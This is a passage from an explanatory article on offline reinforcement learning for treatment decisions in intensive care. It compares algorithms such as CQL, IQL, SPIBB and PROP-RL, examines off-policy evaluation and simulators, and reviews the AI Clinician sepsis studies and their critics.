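For a single decision, this lowers the score of a policy that always gives dose $a$ by $\alpha(1/\pi_\beta(a \mid s) - 1)$. Clinicians gave the rare dose to 5 of 955 patients, so its penalty is $190\alpha$, while the common dose's is about $0.005\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.002$, the rare dose's score falls from 100% to 62%, and the common dose's stays at almost exactly 80%.

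Kumar and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value. This protects against overrating a policy but doesn't ensure that the policy is good. Nambiar and colleagues point out that where clinicians strongly favor some treatments, CQL may mostly repeat those treatments even when others are better. Before training, they draw extra copies of records with uncommon treatments, which weakens the penalty on those treatments. This improved the estimated outcomes in their tests on diabetes and sepsis data. But if only five patients received a treatment, copying their records 20 times doesn't add evidence from any other patients.

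**Implicit Q-learning (IQL)** avoids asking about treatments that aren't in the data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum in the target with a separate estimate, $V(s)$, of how good a state is under the better treatments clinicians actually gave. The algorithm finds $V$ by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

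Here $\tau$ has a different role than in BCQ. At $\tau = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally and $V$ is the average over recorded treatments. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded treatment. In the example, $V$ is 80.2% at $\tau = 0.7$, 80.9% at 0.9 and 86.9% at 0.99. The five lucky survivors therefore have little influence unless $\tau$ is very close to 1.

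To get a policy, IQL imitates the recorded treatments but gives more weight to those that scored better than $V$. The weight is $\exp(\beta(Q-V))$. With $\beta = 3$, the rare dose's share rises from about 0.5% of patients to about 1%. Using a separate $V$ also lets the algorithm average over chance variation in patients' outcomes before it compares treatments. With only five patients, though, averaging can't remove much of that variation, and IQL has no explicit adjustment for small samples.

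**Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB)** counts the records directly. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, set a minimum count $N_\wedge$ and require

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \quad \text{whenever } N(s,a) < N_\wedge$$

The policy can change only how it divides patients among the treatments with enough records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a threshold of 10 records in its experiments. With that threshold, the rare dose would still go to about 0.5% of patients, so records of it could keep growing, though no faster than under clinicians.

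Laroche and colleagues proved that for a high enough threshold, the new policy is very likely to be almost as good as the baseline or better. With 100 states, 25 doses, a discount factor of 0.99, and a permitted shortfall of five percentage points in survival with 95% confidence, their starting condition requires about 2.6 billion records for each dose in each state. This is a worst-case figure, and SPIBB did well in their simulations with far less data, but a threshold of 10 doesn't give a hospital a meaningful guarantee.

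Researchers still use several of these older algorithms. A 2025 hospital study described below uses BCQ, and a 2025 sepsis paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, uses CQL as a main comparison method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes IQL among its offline methods and describes 0.7 as a balanced setting for $\tau$.

### Keeping the whole course of treatment familiar

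Even a policy that chooses a common dose at every step can take patients into states that rarely appear in the records. If half of patients receive no fluid in any given four-hour step, and the choice at each step is independent of the others, fewer than 2% go without fluid for 24 hours. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that CQL does not solve this problem.

*Model-based* methods use the records to build a simulator that predicts how patients change under each treatment, then try out treatments on simulated patients. This exploration poses no risk to real patients, but the simulator may be wrong where records are sparse, and an algorithm searching for high rewards may favor treatments that look good only because of these errors. One solution is to penalize the policy for entering states where the simulator is uncertain.

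Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, use a limit instead of a penalty. Their method, OGSRL, first trains a classifier, the "guardian", to recognize combinations of state and treatment that are well represented in the records. It then searches for the policy with the highest simulated reward that meets two kinds of constraint:

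$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_g^\pi \le c_g \quad \text{and} \quad V_j^\pi \le c_j \text{ for each safety measure } j$$

$V_r^\pi$ is the expected reward. $V_g^\pi$ counts how often simulated patients leave the familiar region, with later steps counting slightly less. The other constraints limit violations of medical thresholds, such as oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. These medical constraints matter because a treatment can be common in the records and still be harmful. But these limits apply to the average over patients, so a policy could satisfy them while a few patients did very badly.

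In theory, with enough data, patients under the learned policy should stay in the familiar region for a set number of steps with high probability. The policy should also be nearly as good as the best one that meets the constraints and keep its true safety costs within their limits. The proofs assume that the probabilities of states and treatments vary smoothly and that every combination inside the familiar region occurs with at least a minimum frequency. Yan and colleagues call the second assumption strong.

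The proof in the May 2025 preprint also has problems. For typical settings (95% confidence and two tolerances, one percentage point apart, for the share of records left outside the region), the stated formula requires only 13 records, while the inequality derived in the proof requires about 15,000. The dataset is large enough for either, but the calculation wrongly assumes that successive steps from one patient are independent. More seriously, the proof infers that one region lies inside another because its volume is smaller, which doesn't follow. The step from the simulator to real patients rests partly on an argument that the preprint calls heuristic. The method may still work well, but the proof doesn't establish the safety guarantee.

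Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database from one hospital system. The policy chose fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours, with a reward that rose as the SOFA organ-failure score fell. Estimated mortality under the policy was 1.38%, compared with 6.32% under clinicians, and total reward was 51% higher. The policy's doses were close to the clinicians' in about 55% of cases. Without the guardian, the same algorithm's doses almost never matched the clinicians', and its simulated patients became so unrealistic that the researchers couldn't estimate mortality.

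The guardian clearly kept the algorithm within what its data covered, but the mortality figure is much weaker evidence. That figure comes from a simulator that finds similar past patients and copies what happened to them next, and the policy was trained in the same kind of simulator. Any error the two simulators share could make the policy look better than it is. Adding the guardian to CQL raised estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%, while bringing the policy closer to clinicians' choices.

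The state description has 13 features, including oxygen levels, urine output and age, but surprisingly it omits blood pressure, the main thing doctors use vasopressors to control. The policy might therefore be unable to distinguish a patient with dangerously low pressure from one with normal pressure. Blood pressure also affects both the dose doctors choose and the patient's chance of survival, so omitting it creates confounding that the hospital's own data could have reduced.

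### Asking the algorithm for less

Instead of naming one best dose, an algorithm can offer the clinician every dose that scores within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best:

$$A_\epsilon(s) = \{a : Q(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \epsilon\}$$

If three doses have cautious survival estimates of 78%, 77.5% and 77%, and the margin is one percentage point, the clinician sees all three and can choose among them using information that isn't in the record, such as how the patient looks or what the family wants. The estimates still have to be cautious, because with plain estimates the list in the earlier example would contain only the rare dose, at 100%.

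The margin also adds up over time. If each choice can lower survival by one percentage point, 20 choices can lower it by up to 20 points. To prevent this, the algorithm can calculate each dose's value assuming the clinician will pick the worst option from every later list. This makes the lists shorter but limits the total loss.

Another approach is to warn clinicians about treatments to avoid. Nambiar and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Fatemi and colleagues for finding states from which a bad outcome is unavoidable, known as *medical dead-ends*. In this method the reward is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A treatment's value $Q_D(s,a)$ is then minus the probability of death, assuming the best possible care afterwards. A state is a dead-end if every treatment in it has a value of −1. The safety rule is

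$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to death 90% of the time even with the best later care, a policy may choose it at most 10% of the time. In practice, a system could flag the treatment and let the doctor choose an alternative. This requires less data, because the algorithm doesn't have to rank all the acceptable treatments.

But a state that appears to be a dead-end in the records may still be treatable. Perhaps nobody tried the treatment that would have worked, or the data may omit decisions to switch patients to comfort care. An algorithm could then label a recoverable state as hopeless, and a warning meant to protect patients could lead doctors to give up on them.

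PROP-RL is the most detailed recent example of a modest approach. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) used it to study loop diuretics, drugs that help clear fluid from the lungs by making the body pass more water. The only decision was whether to give one each day, for up to eight days. The data covered 36,570 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital by patients who needed oxygen soon after arriving through the emergency department. Lee and colleagues trained the policy on 29,765 stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on the other 6,805, from 2019.

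The pipeline condensed 243 features into 60 patient states, then combined BCQ with a simulator that penalizes uncertainty. In 36 of the states, the choice seemed to make little difference to survival, so the pipeline left the decision to clinicians. In another 22, the policy recommended what most clinicians already did. In the other two, it contradicted the majority by always recommending the drug, which clinicians had given about 35% of the time. Patients in those two states tended to be older, with signs of both excess fluid and mild kidney impairment.

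| Patients in the 2019 test data | Stays | Estimated mortality, clinicians | Estimated mortality, policy | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,805 | 6.22% | 5.70% | 0.52 (−0.03 to 1.05) |
| Those who entered either of the two states | 2,152 | 3.80% | 2.22% | 1.58 (0.38 to 2.75) |

These are off-policy estimates, calculated from records of patients whom clinicians had treated. For the whole group, the interval just includes zero. The result for the two states is stronger, but it rests on the equivalent of only about 550 stays because the policy differs from usual practice there.

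Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the pipeline to see what each contributed. Without deferral to clinicians, none of the policies had enough matching patients for a reliable estimate. With deferral but only one split of the data and one definition of the states, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.46%, higher than the clinicians' 6.22%. A hospital that ran this simpler procedure once could have ended up with that policy.

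Deferring also means fewer alerts, and clinicians start to ignore systems that alert them too often. But "little difference" here refers only to deaths in hospital, so a diuretic could still damage a patient's kidneys in a state where it doesn't affect survival.

### Confounding and untried treatments

All these methods guard against having too few records of a treatment, but not against confounding. In the earlier example of a drug that doctors gave mostly to severe cases, the one-sided 95% lower bounds on survival are about 64% with the drug and 80% without it. A pessimistic algorithm without data on severity would therefore withhold a drug that saves lives. BCQ and SPIBB would also allow withholding it, because both options are common in the records.

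The same concern applies to the two states in which PROP-RL disagreed with clinicians. Doctors may have withheld diuretics from the patients who seemed most fragile, for reasons they didn't record. Those who got the drug would then have done better even if it had no effect. Lee and colleagues used a broad set of features to reduce this risk, but they acknowledge that some confounding may remain and call for prospective testing.

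These methods also cannot reveal the effect of a treatment that nobody has tried. If a dose has no records, BCQ excludes it, CQL's penalty on it has no upper limit, IQL never trains on it, and SPIBB never gives it because clinicians never did. Researchers could lower the thresholds and penalties, but any estimate of the dose's effect would then be a guess based on other doses.

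## Can a policy be tested before it treats anyone?

A hospital should not treat patients with a policy learned offline until there is evidence that the policy is safe, but the most direct evidence would come from treating patients with it. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem". The two main substitutes are off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have done under the new policy, and simulation, which tries the policy on virtual patients. Both can expose some bad policies, but they can also make a bad policy look good.

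### Reweighting past patients

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to past patients whose treatment matched what the new policy would have chosen. Patient $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $T_i$ is the patient's number of decisions. The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns, $R_i$:

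$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i R_i$$

Suppose 100 patients each face one decision, and clinicians give each a high dose with a probability of 20%. The new policy would give everyone the high dose. In the records, 20 patients got the high dose and 15 of them survived. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the other 80 get a weight of zero. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is 15 × 5 / 100, or 75%.

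This is correct on average if the probabilities are right and there is no confounding, but any single estimate can be far off. If chance had put 25 patients on the high dose and 22 had survived, the estimate would be 110%. The weights multiply over many decisions, and the errors become enormous. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as 100 and death as −100 in their sepsis data, and their estimates from unweighted methods fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude.

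*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The estimate in the second case becomes 22/25, or 88%. It can no longer go above the best outcome in the records, but it is biased when few patients match. If one patient has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that patient's outcome.

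The patients whose treatment matches the policy may also be unusual. When Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted method to compare several sepsis policies, never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared best. The only patients who matched this policy were those whom clinicians had left untreated, and most of them had been less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same danger for a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients. Clinicians rarely do that, so the critical patients in the records, who account for most of the deaths, get weights close to zero.

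The weights also depend on $\pi_\beta$, which researchers must estimate because clinicians don't choose doses by a known formula. If clinicians chose a treatment 2% of the time and the model estimates 1%, the weight on that patient's record doubles, and two such errors in one stay quadruple it.

### How many patients the estimate really uses

The *effective sample size* shows how many equally weighted patients would give about as much information as the weighted ones:

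$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four.

Like coverage, the share of records that follow the policy throughout shrinks quickly as decisions accumulate. A three-day stay has 18 four-hour decisions. If clinicians chose the policy's dose half the time, independently at each step, $0.5^{18}$ of the records, or about one in 262,000, would match the policy at every decision. At 90% agreement, about 15% would.

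Gottesman and colleagues had data on 19,275 patients. If each patient's record contained 18 decisions, and the policy had a 50% chance of agreeing with the clinicians on each one, a dataset of that size would probably contain no patient whose treatment matched the policy throughout. At 90% agreement, it would contain about 2,900. Estimating a death rate of around 20% to within two percentage points takes about 1,500 matching patients, which would require roughly 10,000 patient records at 90% agreement and 400 million at 50%.

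Short stays are much more likely to match the policy at every step. Even if the policy and the clinicians agree on only 50% of decisions, a patient with four decisions has a one in 16 chance of matching. In theory, the few long stays that match get weights large enough to make up for their rarity, but the data may not contain any. When Gottesman and colleagues tested their learned policy on 3,855 patients, on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

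Recent studies have the same problem. Rhee reports an effective sample size of 93.6 for one analysis of 44,894 stroke patients, which is 0.21% of the total and below the common minimum of 10% that Rhee cites. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that, for 500 patients, the effective sample size was 500 for the clinicians' own behaviour but 1.0 for a learned comparison policy, because a single patient had more than 99.9% of the weight. The study therefore relies on a different estimator, described below.

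Researchers can raise the number by making the policy less strict. Sun and Tang evaluate a version that follows the learned policy with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise chooses as clinicians would. Each recorded treatment that differs from the learned policy then multiplies the patient's weight by $\varepsilon$ instead of zero, so the patient still counts. But the estimate is for this version of the policy, which chooses as clinicians would a tenth of the time when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

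All this favors policies that stay close to current practice. At 90% agreement, a policy changes fewer than two of a patient's 18 decisions on average, so there is enough data to evaluate it, but it can improve care less. A policy that treats sepsis in a new way might save many more lives, but researchers could not tell from the records. Gottesman and colleagues accept this limit and advise researchers to look for the best treatment only among those that clinicians have often used.

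A large effective sample size does not protect against confounding. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a policy is probably safe to use if its interval is narrow and lies above the behaviour policy's value, but this is true only if the records include the reasons for treatment. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients with unrecorded severity, a policy of treating everyone has an effective sample size of 1,000, yet importance sampling would estimate its death rate at 33.6% instead of the true 24%.

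### Predicting outcomes instead

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the weights. It trains a model to predict the return after each treatment, assuming that the new policy makes all the later decisions. Each round of training fits the model to targets from the round before:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')}\left[\left(r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}[Q_k(s',a')] - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

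This is nearly the same as Q-learning, except that the target uses the treatment the policy would choose instead of the one with the highest estimate. After enough rounds, researchers average the predictions over patients' first recorded states to get the policy's value.

Fitted Q-evaluation can learn from every recorded step, even if the rest of that patient's treatment differed from the policy. But when the policy chooses a dose that clinicians rarely gave, the method is prone to the same extrapolation error as Q-learning. Effective sample size can't be used to detect this problem, because it is calculated from importance weights, which fitted Q-evaluation doesn't use.

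*Doubly robust estimation* starts with a model's predictions and uses importance weights to correct them. It works backwards from the end of each patient's stay, starting from zero:

$$\hat V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\hat V(s_t)$ is the model's prediction under the new policy, and the term in brackets is how much better or worse the patient did than predicted. Suppose the model had predicted 85% survival in the example where 22 of 25 high-dose patients survived. Actual survival was 88%, three points higher. The 25 patients' weights add up to 125, which is divided by 100, so the estimate is 85 + 1.25 × 3, or about 89%, compared with 110% from plain importance sampling.

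The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the model or the treatment probabilities are right. It offers little protection if both are wrong, and *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that it still depends on the effective sample size. If no patient's treatment matches the policy, there are no data to correct the model's predictions. In Gottesman and colleagues' tests, a weighted version of this method suggested that the learned policy was better than clinicians, but the apparent advantage disappeared when they used a weighted method without a model.

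They also built a simulator from the records and ran the policy in it. In their scoring, the clinicians' death rate of 21% corresponds to a value of about 30, and a death rate of zero to about 50. The policy's estimated value in the simulator was around 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

Some researchers now report several estimates together. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling, a weighted doubly robust estimate and a simulator learned from the data. Disagreement between such methods is a useful warning, but agreement is less informative because any error in the records they share would affect them all.

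### Checking the evaluation methods

One check is to evaluate policies that are obviously bad. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Position*, using sepsis records from MIMIC-III. Their ten policies included some deliberately naive ones, such as choosing doses at random or always giving the maximum. They compared the policies using nine measures, three rewards and 13 groups of patients, with five random seeds each, for 17,550 evaluations in total.

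The results below use a reward based on NEWS2, a score that hospitals use to detect deterioration. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum dose for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

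Weighted importance sampling rated random dosing above the clinicians, whose actual average was −4.39, and above both offline algorithms in the table. The doubly robust method rated every policy far above the clinicians, and giving everyone the maximum dose came second out of ten. The ranking also depended on the reward. Conservative Q-learning won most often when the reward was for survival, but imitating clinicians beat all the reinforcement learning methods when the reward was based on the SOFA organ-failure score.

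Luo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the estimated treatment probabilities. The model's largest errors tended to be on treatments to which it gave low probabilities, and those treatments produce the largest weights. A standard method for improving the probabilities made the extreme weights even larger. The study covers only one dataset, but any hospital could easily check whether its own evaluation scores random dosing above its clinicians' decisions, which would show that something is wrong with the evaluation.

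Gottesman and colleagues found a similar flaw in an informal method that some researchers had used. The method plots death rates against the difference between the dose patients got and the dose the policy recommended. Death rates were lowest where the two doses matched, which seemed to support the policy. But policies that recommended random doses or no treatment produced plots of the same shape. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will appear to work.

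Researchers can't use hospital records to measure the error in an estimate of a policy's value, because they don't know the true value. Hargrave and colleagues therefore built EpiCare, a simulator in which they could measure the error. They invented eight diseases, each with hidden states that respond differently to 16 treatments. For each disease they simulated a sequentially randomised trial with 131,072 patients, trained policies on the results, and estimated the policies' returns with five off-policy methods. Then they ran each policy on 1,000 new simulated patients.

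Conservative Q-learning did best overall. On the first disease, its average return was 79, at most about 37 points better than simulated standard care. Across the eight diseases, the typical error in estimating its return was 11 points with weighted importance sampling, but between 38 and 106 points with the other four methods, which is at least as large as the benefit. Weighted importance sampling wasn't reliable either, since its typical error for implicit Q-learning was 35 points. The estimates were reasonably accurate only for two policies that stayed close to the behaviour policy.

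The results in EpiCare also depended on the amount and type of data. No algorithm beat standard care with fewer than about 2,000 simulated patients, while the largest real trial of this type had 2,876. Randomised treatment of the simulated patients also produced much more useful data than records of good care. When Hargrave and colleagues replaced the randomised data with records of simulated standard care, the return on the first disease fell from 79 to 54 for conservative Q-learning and from 77 to −60 for ordinary deep Q-learning.

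Hargrave and colleagues expect off-policy methods to do even worse with real patients. That seems likely, but they used invented diseases and didn't test fitted Q-evaluation or doubly robust estimation. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* presents a newer simulator that extends this kind of testing to variable decision times and to safety during treatment as well as final results. Both additions changed the conclusions about which policies were better.

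### When the evaluation repeats the data's mistakes

Frost and colleagues studied what happens when researchers train and evaluate a policy on the same data after binning has distorted it. Binning averages irregular records into equal blocks of time. Of the 50 studies they reviewed, 43 used binning or a similar method.

In records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, clinicians typically raised the insulin 14 minutes after a high glucose reading and lowered it eight minutes after a low one. With delays that short, even one-hour blocks often contained both the reading and the response, which is why binning the data into blocks of time so often reversed cause and effect. Averaging the readings within a block also hid dangerous ones. A glucose level of 3 mmol/L is too low and 11 is too high, but their average of 7 looks normal. Some blocks contained several dose changes, which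 binning merged into one.

To test whether this matters for treatment, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, ten each of adults, adolescents and children. They used 18 for training, six for validation and six for testing. The simulated clinician was an algorithm that had learned by trial and error in the simulator. They stopped its training early so that its treatment was competent but left room for improvement. Each insulin rate it chose lasted for a random period of ten minutes to two hours.

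Frost and colleagues made four versions of the resulting records. One kept the original timing, one split every decision into ten-minute steps, and the other two used two-hour and four-hour blocks. They trained imitation, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning algorithms on each version. They repeated each training run 50 times and tested the policies on simulated stays of up to 48 hours.

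Implicit and conservative Q-learning both clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on the original timing. The policies trained on four-hour blocks all did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timing. Performance fell less with ten-minute steps, but only implicit Q-learning still outperformed the clinician, and only modestly.

Fitted Q-evaluation failed to detect the damage. On binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. The policies had learned to exploit patterns that binning had created, and the evaluation model had learned the same patterns. A hospital relying only on these estimates could have started a trial of a policy worse than its current care.

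The predictions were fairly accurate on data with the original timing. That is encouraging, but the simulated clinician used only information in the records to make decisions, so there was no hidden confounding. In a hospital, fixing the timing would remove only one source of error. The simulated intervals were also random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. A related timing error affects many studies of sepsis.

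### What makes a simulator trustworthy

The virtual patients in this trial came from the UVA/Padova simulator, which has unusually strong credentials. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it as a substitute for animal studies of certain insulin treatments, including the algorithms in an "artificial pancreas" that adjusts insulin automatically. According to UVA Health, the University of Virginia's health system, this cut development time from several years to six months. The FDA's decision let investigators go straight from simulation to a trial in people, but they still had to run that trial.

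The simulator consists of equations for how food leaves the stomach, how glucose moves between blood and tissue, and how injected insulin reaches the blood. Its 300 virtual patients differ in properties such as weight and sensitivity to insulin. Because the equations describe known physiology, researchers don't have to infer the effect of insulin from records of which patients got more of it.

The simulator's developers also tested parts of it against experiments. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes their work to improve how the 2013 version represents low blood sugar. They used data from experiments in which investigators deliberately lowered the glucose of 32 people with type 1 diabetes to 50 mg/dl. A simplified model fitted the readings above 60 mg/dl, but below that its predictions were lower than the real readings. The developers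 had expected this because the model left out the hormones that the body uses to raise its glucose. They then added glucagon, the main one, to the simulator.

A model can forecast accurately under current care and still be wrong about treatment. For example, because patients with high glucose usually get more insulin, a model trained on their records could misjudge the effect of raising the dose. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* therefore argues for testing whether a simulated patient responds plausibly to changes in insulin and food.

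A simulator is also reliable only for the situations it was built for. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions for a single meal only. Both treat a patient's insulin sensitivity as constant, so the same meal has the same effect at breakfast and dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that a 2017 version added changes over the day and produced glucose patterns close to real ones. Frost and colleagues simulated 48-hour stays, which go well beyond a single meal. This matters less for their main finding, because they compared policies within the same simulator. It would matter more for a claim that one of the policies was ready for patients.

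Even within its proper range, the simulator is better for ruling out algorithms than for proving they work. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in people. But simulating a day takes under two seconds, so developers can test algorithms in extreme situations that would be dangerous for a patient and discard the ones that fail.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated patients to test policies for setting ventilators. Their simulator models airflow, gas exchange and blood flow. They created 98 "digital twins" of patients with respiratory failure by choosing starting conditions (such as lung stiffness) from a range based on patients at a hospital in Aachen, Germany. A digital twin usually models one particular person, but these are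 closer to a varied group of virtual patients.

The policies were trained on records of 11,585 patients and evaluated in two ways. The last column shows how often each policy kept oxygen, carbon dioxide and airway pressure within safe limits in the simulator.

| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | Within safe limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41.8% |
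| Conservative Q-learning | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 48.0% |

Fitted Q-evaluation rated conservative Q-learning well above clinicians, but in the simulator it stayed within the limits less often than they did. Yu and colleagues see this as evidence that off-policy evaluation is weak. That may be so, but the two tests also measure different things. Fitted Q-evaluation used survival to 90 days, a severity score and the pressure used to inflate the lungs, while the simulator test covered only gas exchange and peak pressure, so a policy could do better on one and worse on the other. The differences in the simulator are also small. The new method's lead over clinicians is equivalent to four of the 98 simulated patients.

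Yu and colleagues cite earlier studies that validated their simulator, but they don't report a regulatory decision like the FDA's. Their result is a good reason to investigate a policy further before a trial, but it is weaker evidence that the policy would help patients.

Sepsis doesn't appear to have a simulator with comparable credentials. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* combines reinforcement learning with a model of the heart and blood vessels, which covers part of the problem. It uses no off-policy evaluation, on the grounds that the method is too unreliable for sepsis. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites earlier work in which even powerful models of patients' histories couldn't clearly separate those who would die from those who would survive.

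Diabetes is much easier to simulate than sepsis. An insulin algorithm mainly controls one quantity, blood glucose, which a sensor can measure every few minutes, and the effect of a dose shows within hours. A sepsis simulator would have to link fluid and vasopressor doses to blood pressure, then to damage in several organs, and then to deaths that may occur weeks later, while the infection and the body's response to it keep changing. Developers could test such a simulator by giving its virtual patients the treatments from past randomised trials and checking whether it reproduced the differences in survival. Passing this test would support using the simulator for similar treatments, but not for combinations that no trial has compared.

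## What did the sepsis studies find, and have randomised trials agreed?

Nobody has a trusted simulator of sepsis, but investigators have run large randomised trials of the treatments that sepsis algorithms choose. The best-known learned policies recommended less fluid, more vasopressor, and wider and earlier use of a second drug, vasopressin. Trials haven't shown that any of these changes saves lives. But the trials were designed to answer different questions from the algorithms, so some of the earlier findings remain unsettled.

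### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues suspected that doctors' use of fluids and vasopressors was harming some patients. They built the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system, to look for better doses, and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). The study used records from 96,000 patients with sepsis in American intensive care units, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

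Every four hours the system chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and many later studies copied this set-up. Sun and Tang describe each action as combining the total volume of fluid in the interval with the highest vasopressor dose, so ten minutes at a high vasopressor dose counted the same as four hours. Gottesman and colleagues used a similar list, in which the first level was no treatment and the other four were quartiles of the doses doctors had prescribed. A "high" dose on such a scale is high relative to what doctors prescribed, and may or may not be dangerous.

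Returns in the AI Clinician ranged from −100 to +100 and represented 90-day survival. Ignoring discounting, a value of 40 corresponds to 70% survival, and each extra percentage point of survival adds two points. The researchers found the best policy by policy iteration, which calculates the value of a starting policy in every state, switches each state to the treatment with the highest value, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The result is exactly optimal for the model of patients they built from the records, but that model can still be wrong about real patients.

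On average, the resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Komorowski and colleagues reported that the policy's estimated value was reliably higher than the doctors' and that, in a separate group of patients, deaths were least common where the doctors' doses had matched the policy's.

The first finding relies on off-policy evaluation, so it has the problems that long stays and hidden confounding cause. The second adds only weak independent support, because Gottesman and colleagues got the same pattern from random doses.

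Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) instead examined the treatments that the system recommended for individual patients, in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* An average death rate can hide harm to a small group of patients. Suppose a policy lowers the death rate from 20% to 18% in 95% of patients but raises it from 20% to 40% in the other 5%. The overall rate falls to 19.1%, so the policy looks better than the doctors even though it doubles the risk for one patient in 20. A doctor who reads the recommendations patient by patient might notice this.

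Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour intervals, because a patient's condition can change much faster than that. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* with more detail about their method, partly because the work had brought together two research communities with different habits. The added detail could clear up misunderstandings, but neither side could use the same historical records to settle whether the policy would help new patients.

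### Which readings did the doctor see?

The four-hour interval can also make the algorithm use the result of a treatment as if it were the reason for giving it. Suppose our patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 mm Hg at 8:00. A nurse starts norepinephrine at 8:30, and the pressure is 70 at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00. The average of the four readings is 65, the guideline's target.

If researchers pair the average blood pressure from 8:00 to 12:00 with the treatment given in those same hours, the data show a patient with acceptable pressure who received norepinephrine, even though the doctor saw a pressure of 50. The algorithm then learns an inaccurate pattern of which patients doctors treat. It also misses most of the drug's effect, because the starting state already includes the rise in pressure. In use, the policy receives only readings taken before each decision, whereas its training inputs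 also included readings taken after treatment began.

The AI Clinician and many of its successors turned each four-hour interval into one step, with the treatments from that interval as the action. Any such study that also averages the patient's measurements over the whole interval has this problem. Sun and Tang avoid it by pairing measurements up to the end of one interval with treatments from the next. In the example, they would pair the measurements up to 12:00 with the treatment from 12:00 to 16:00.

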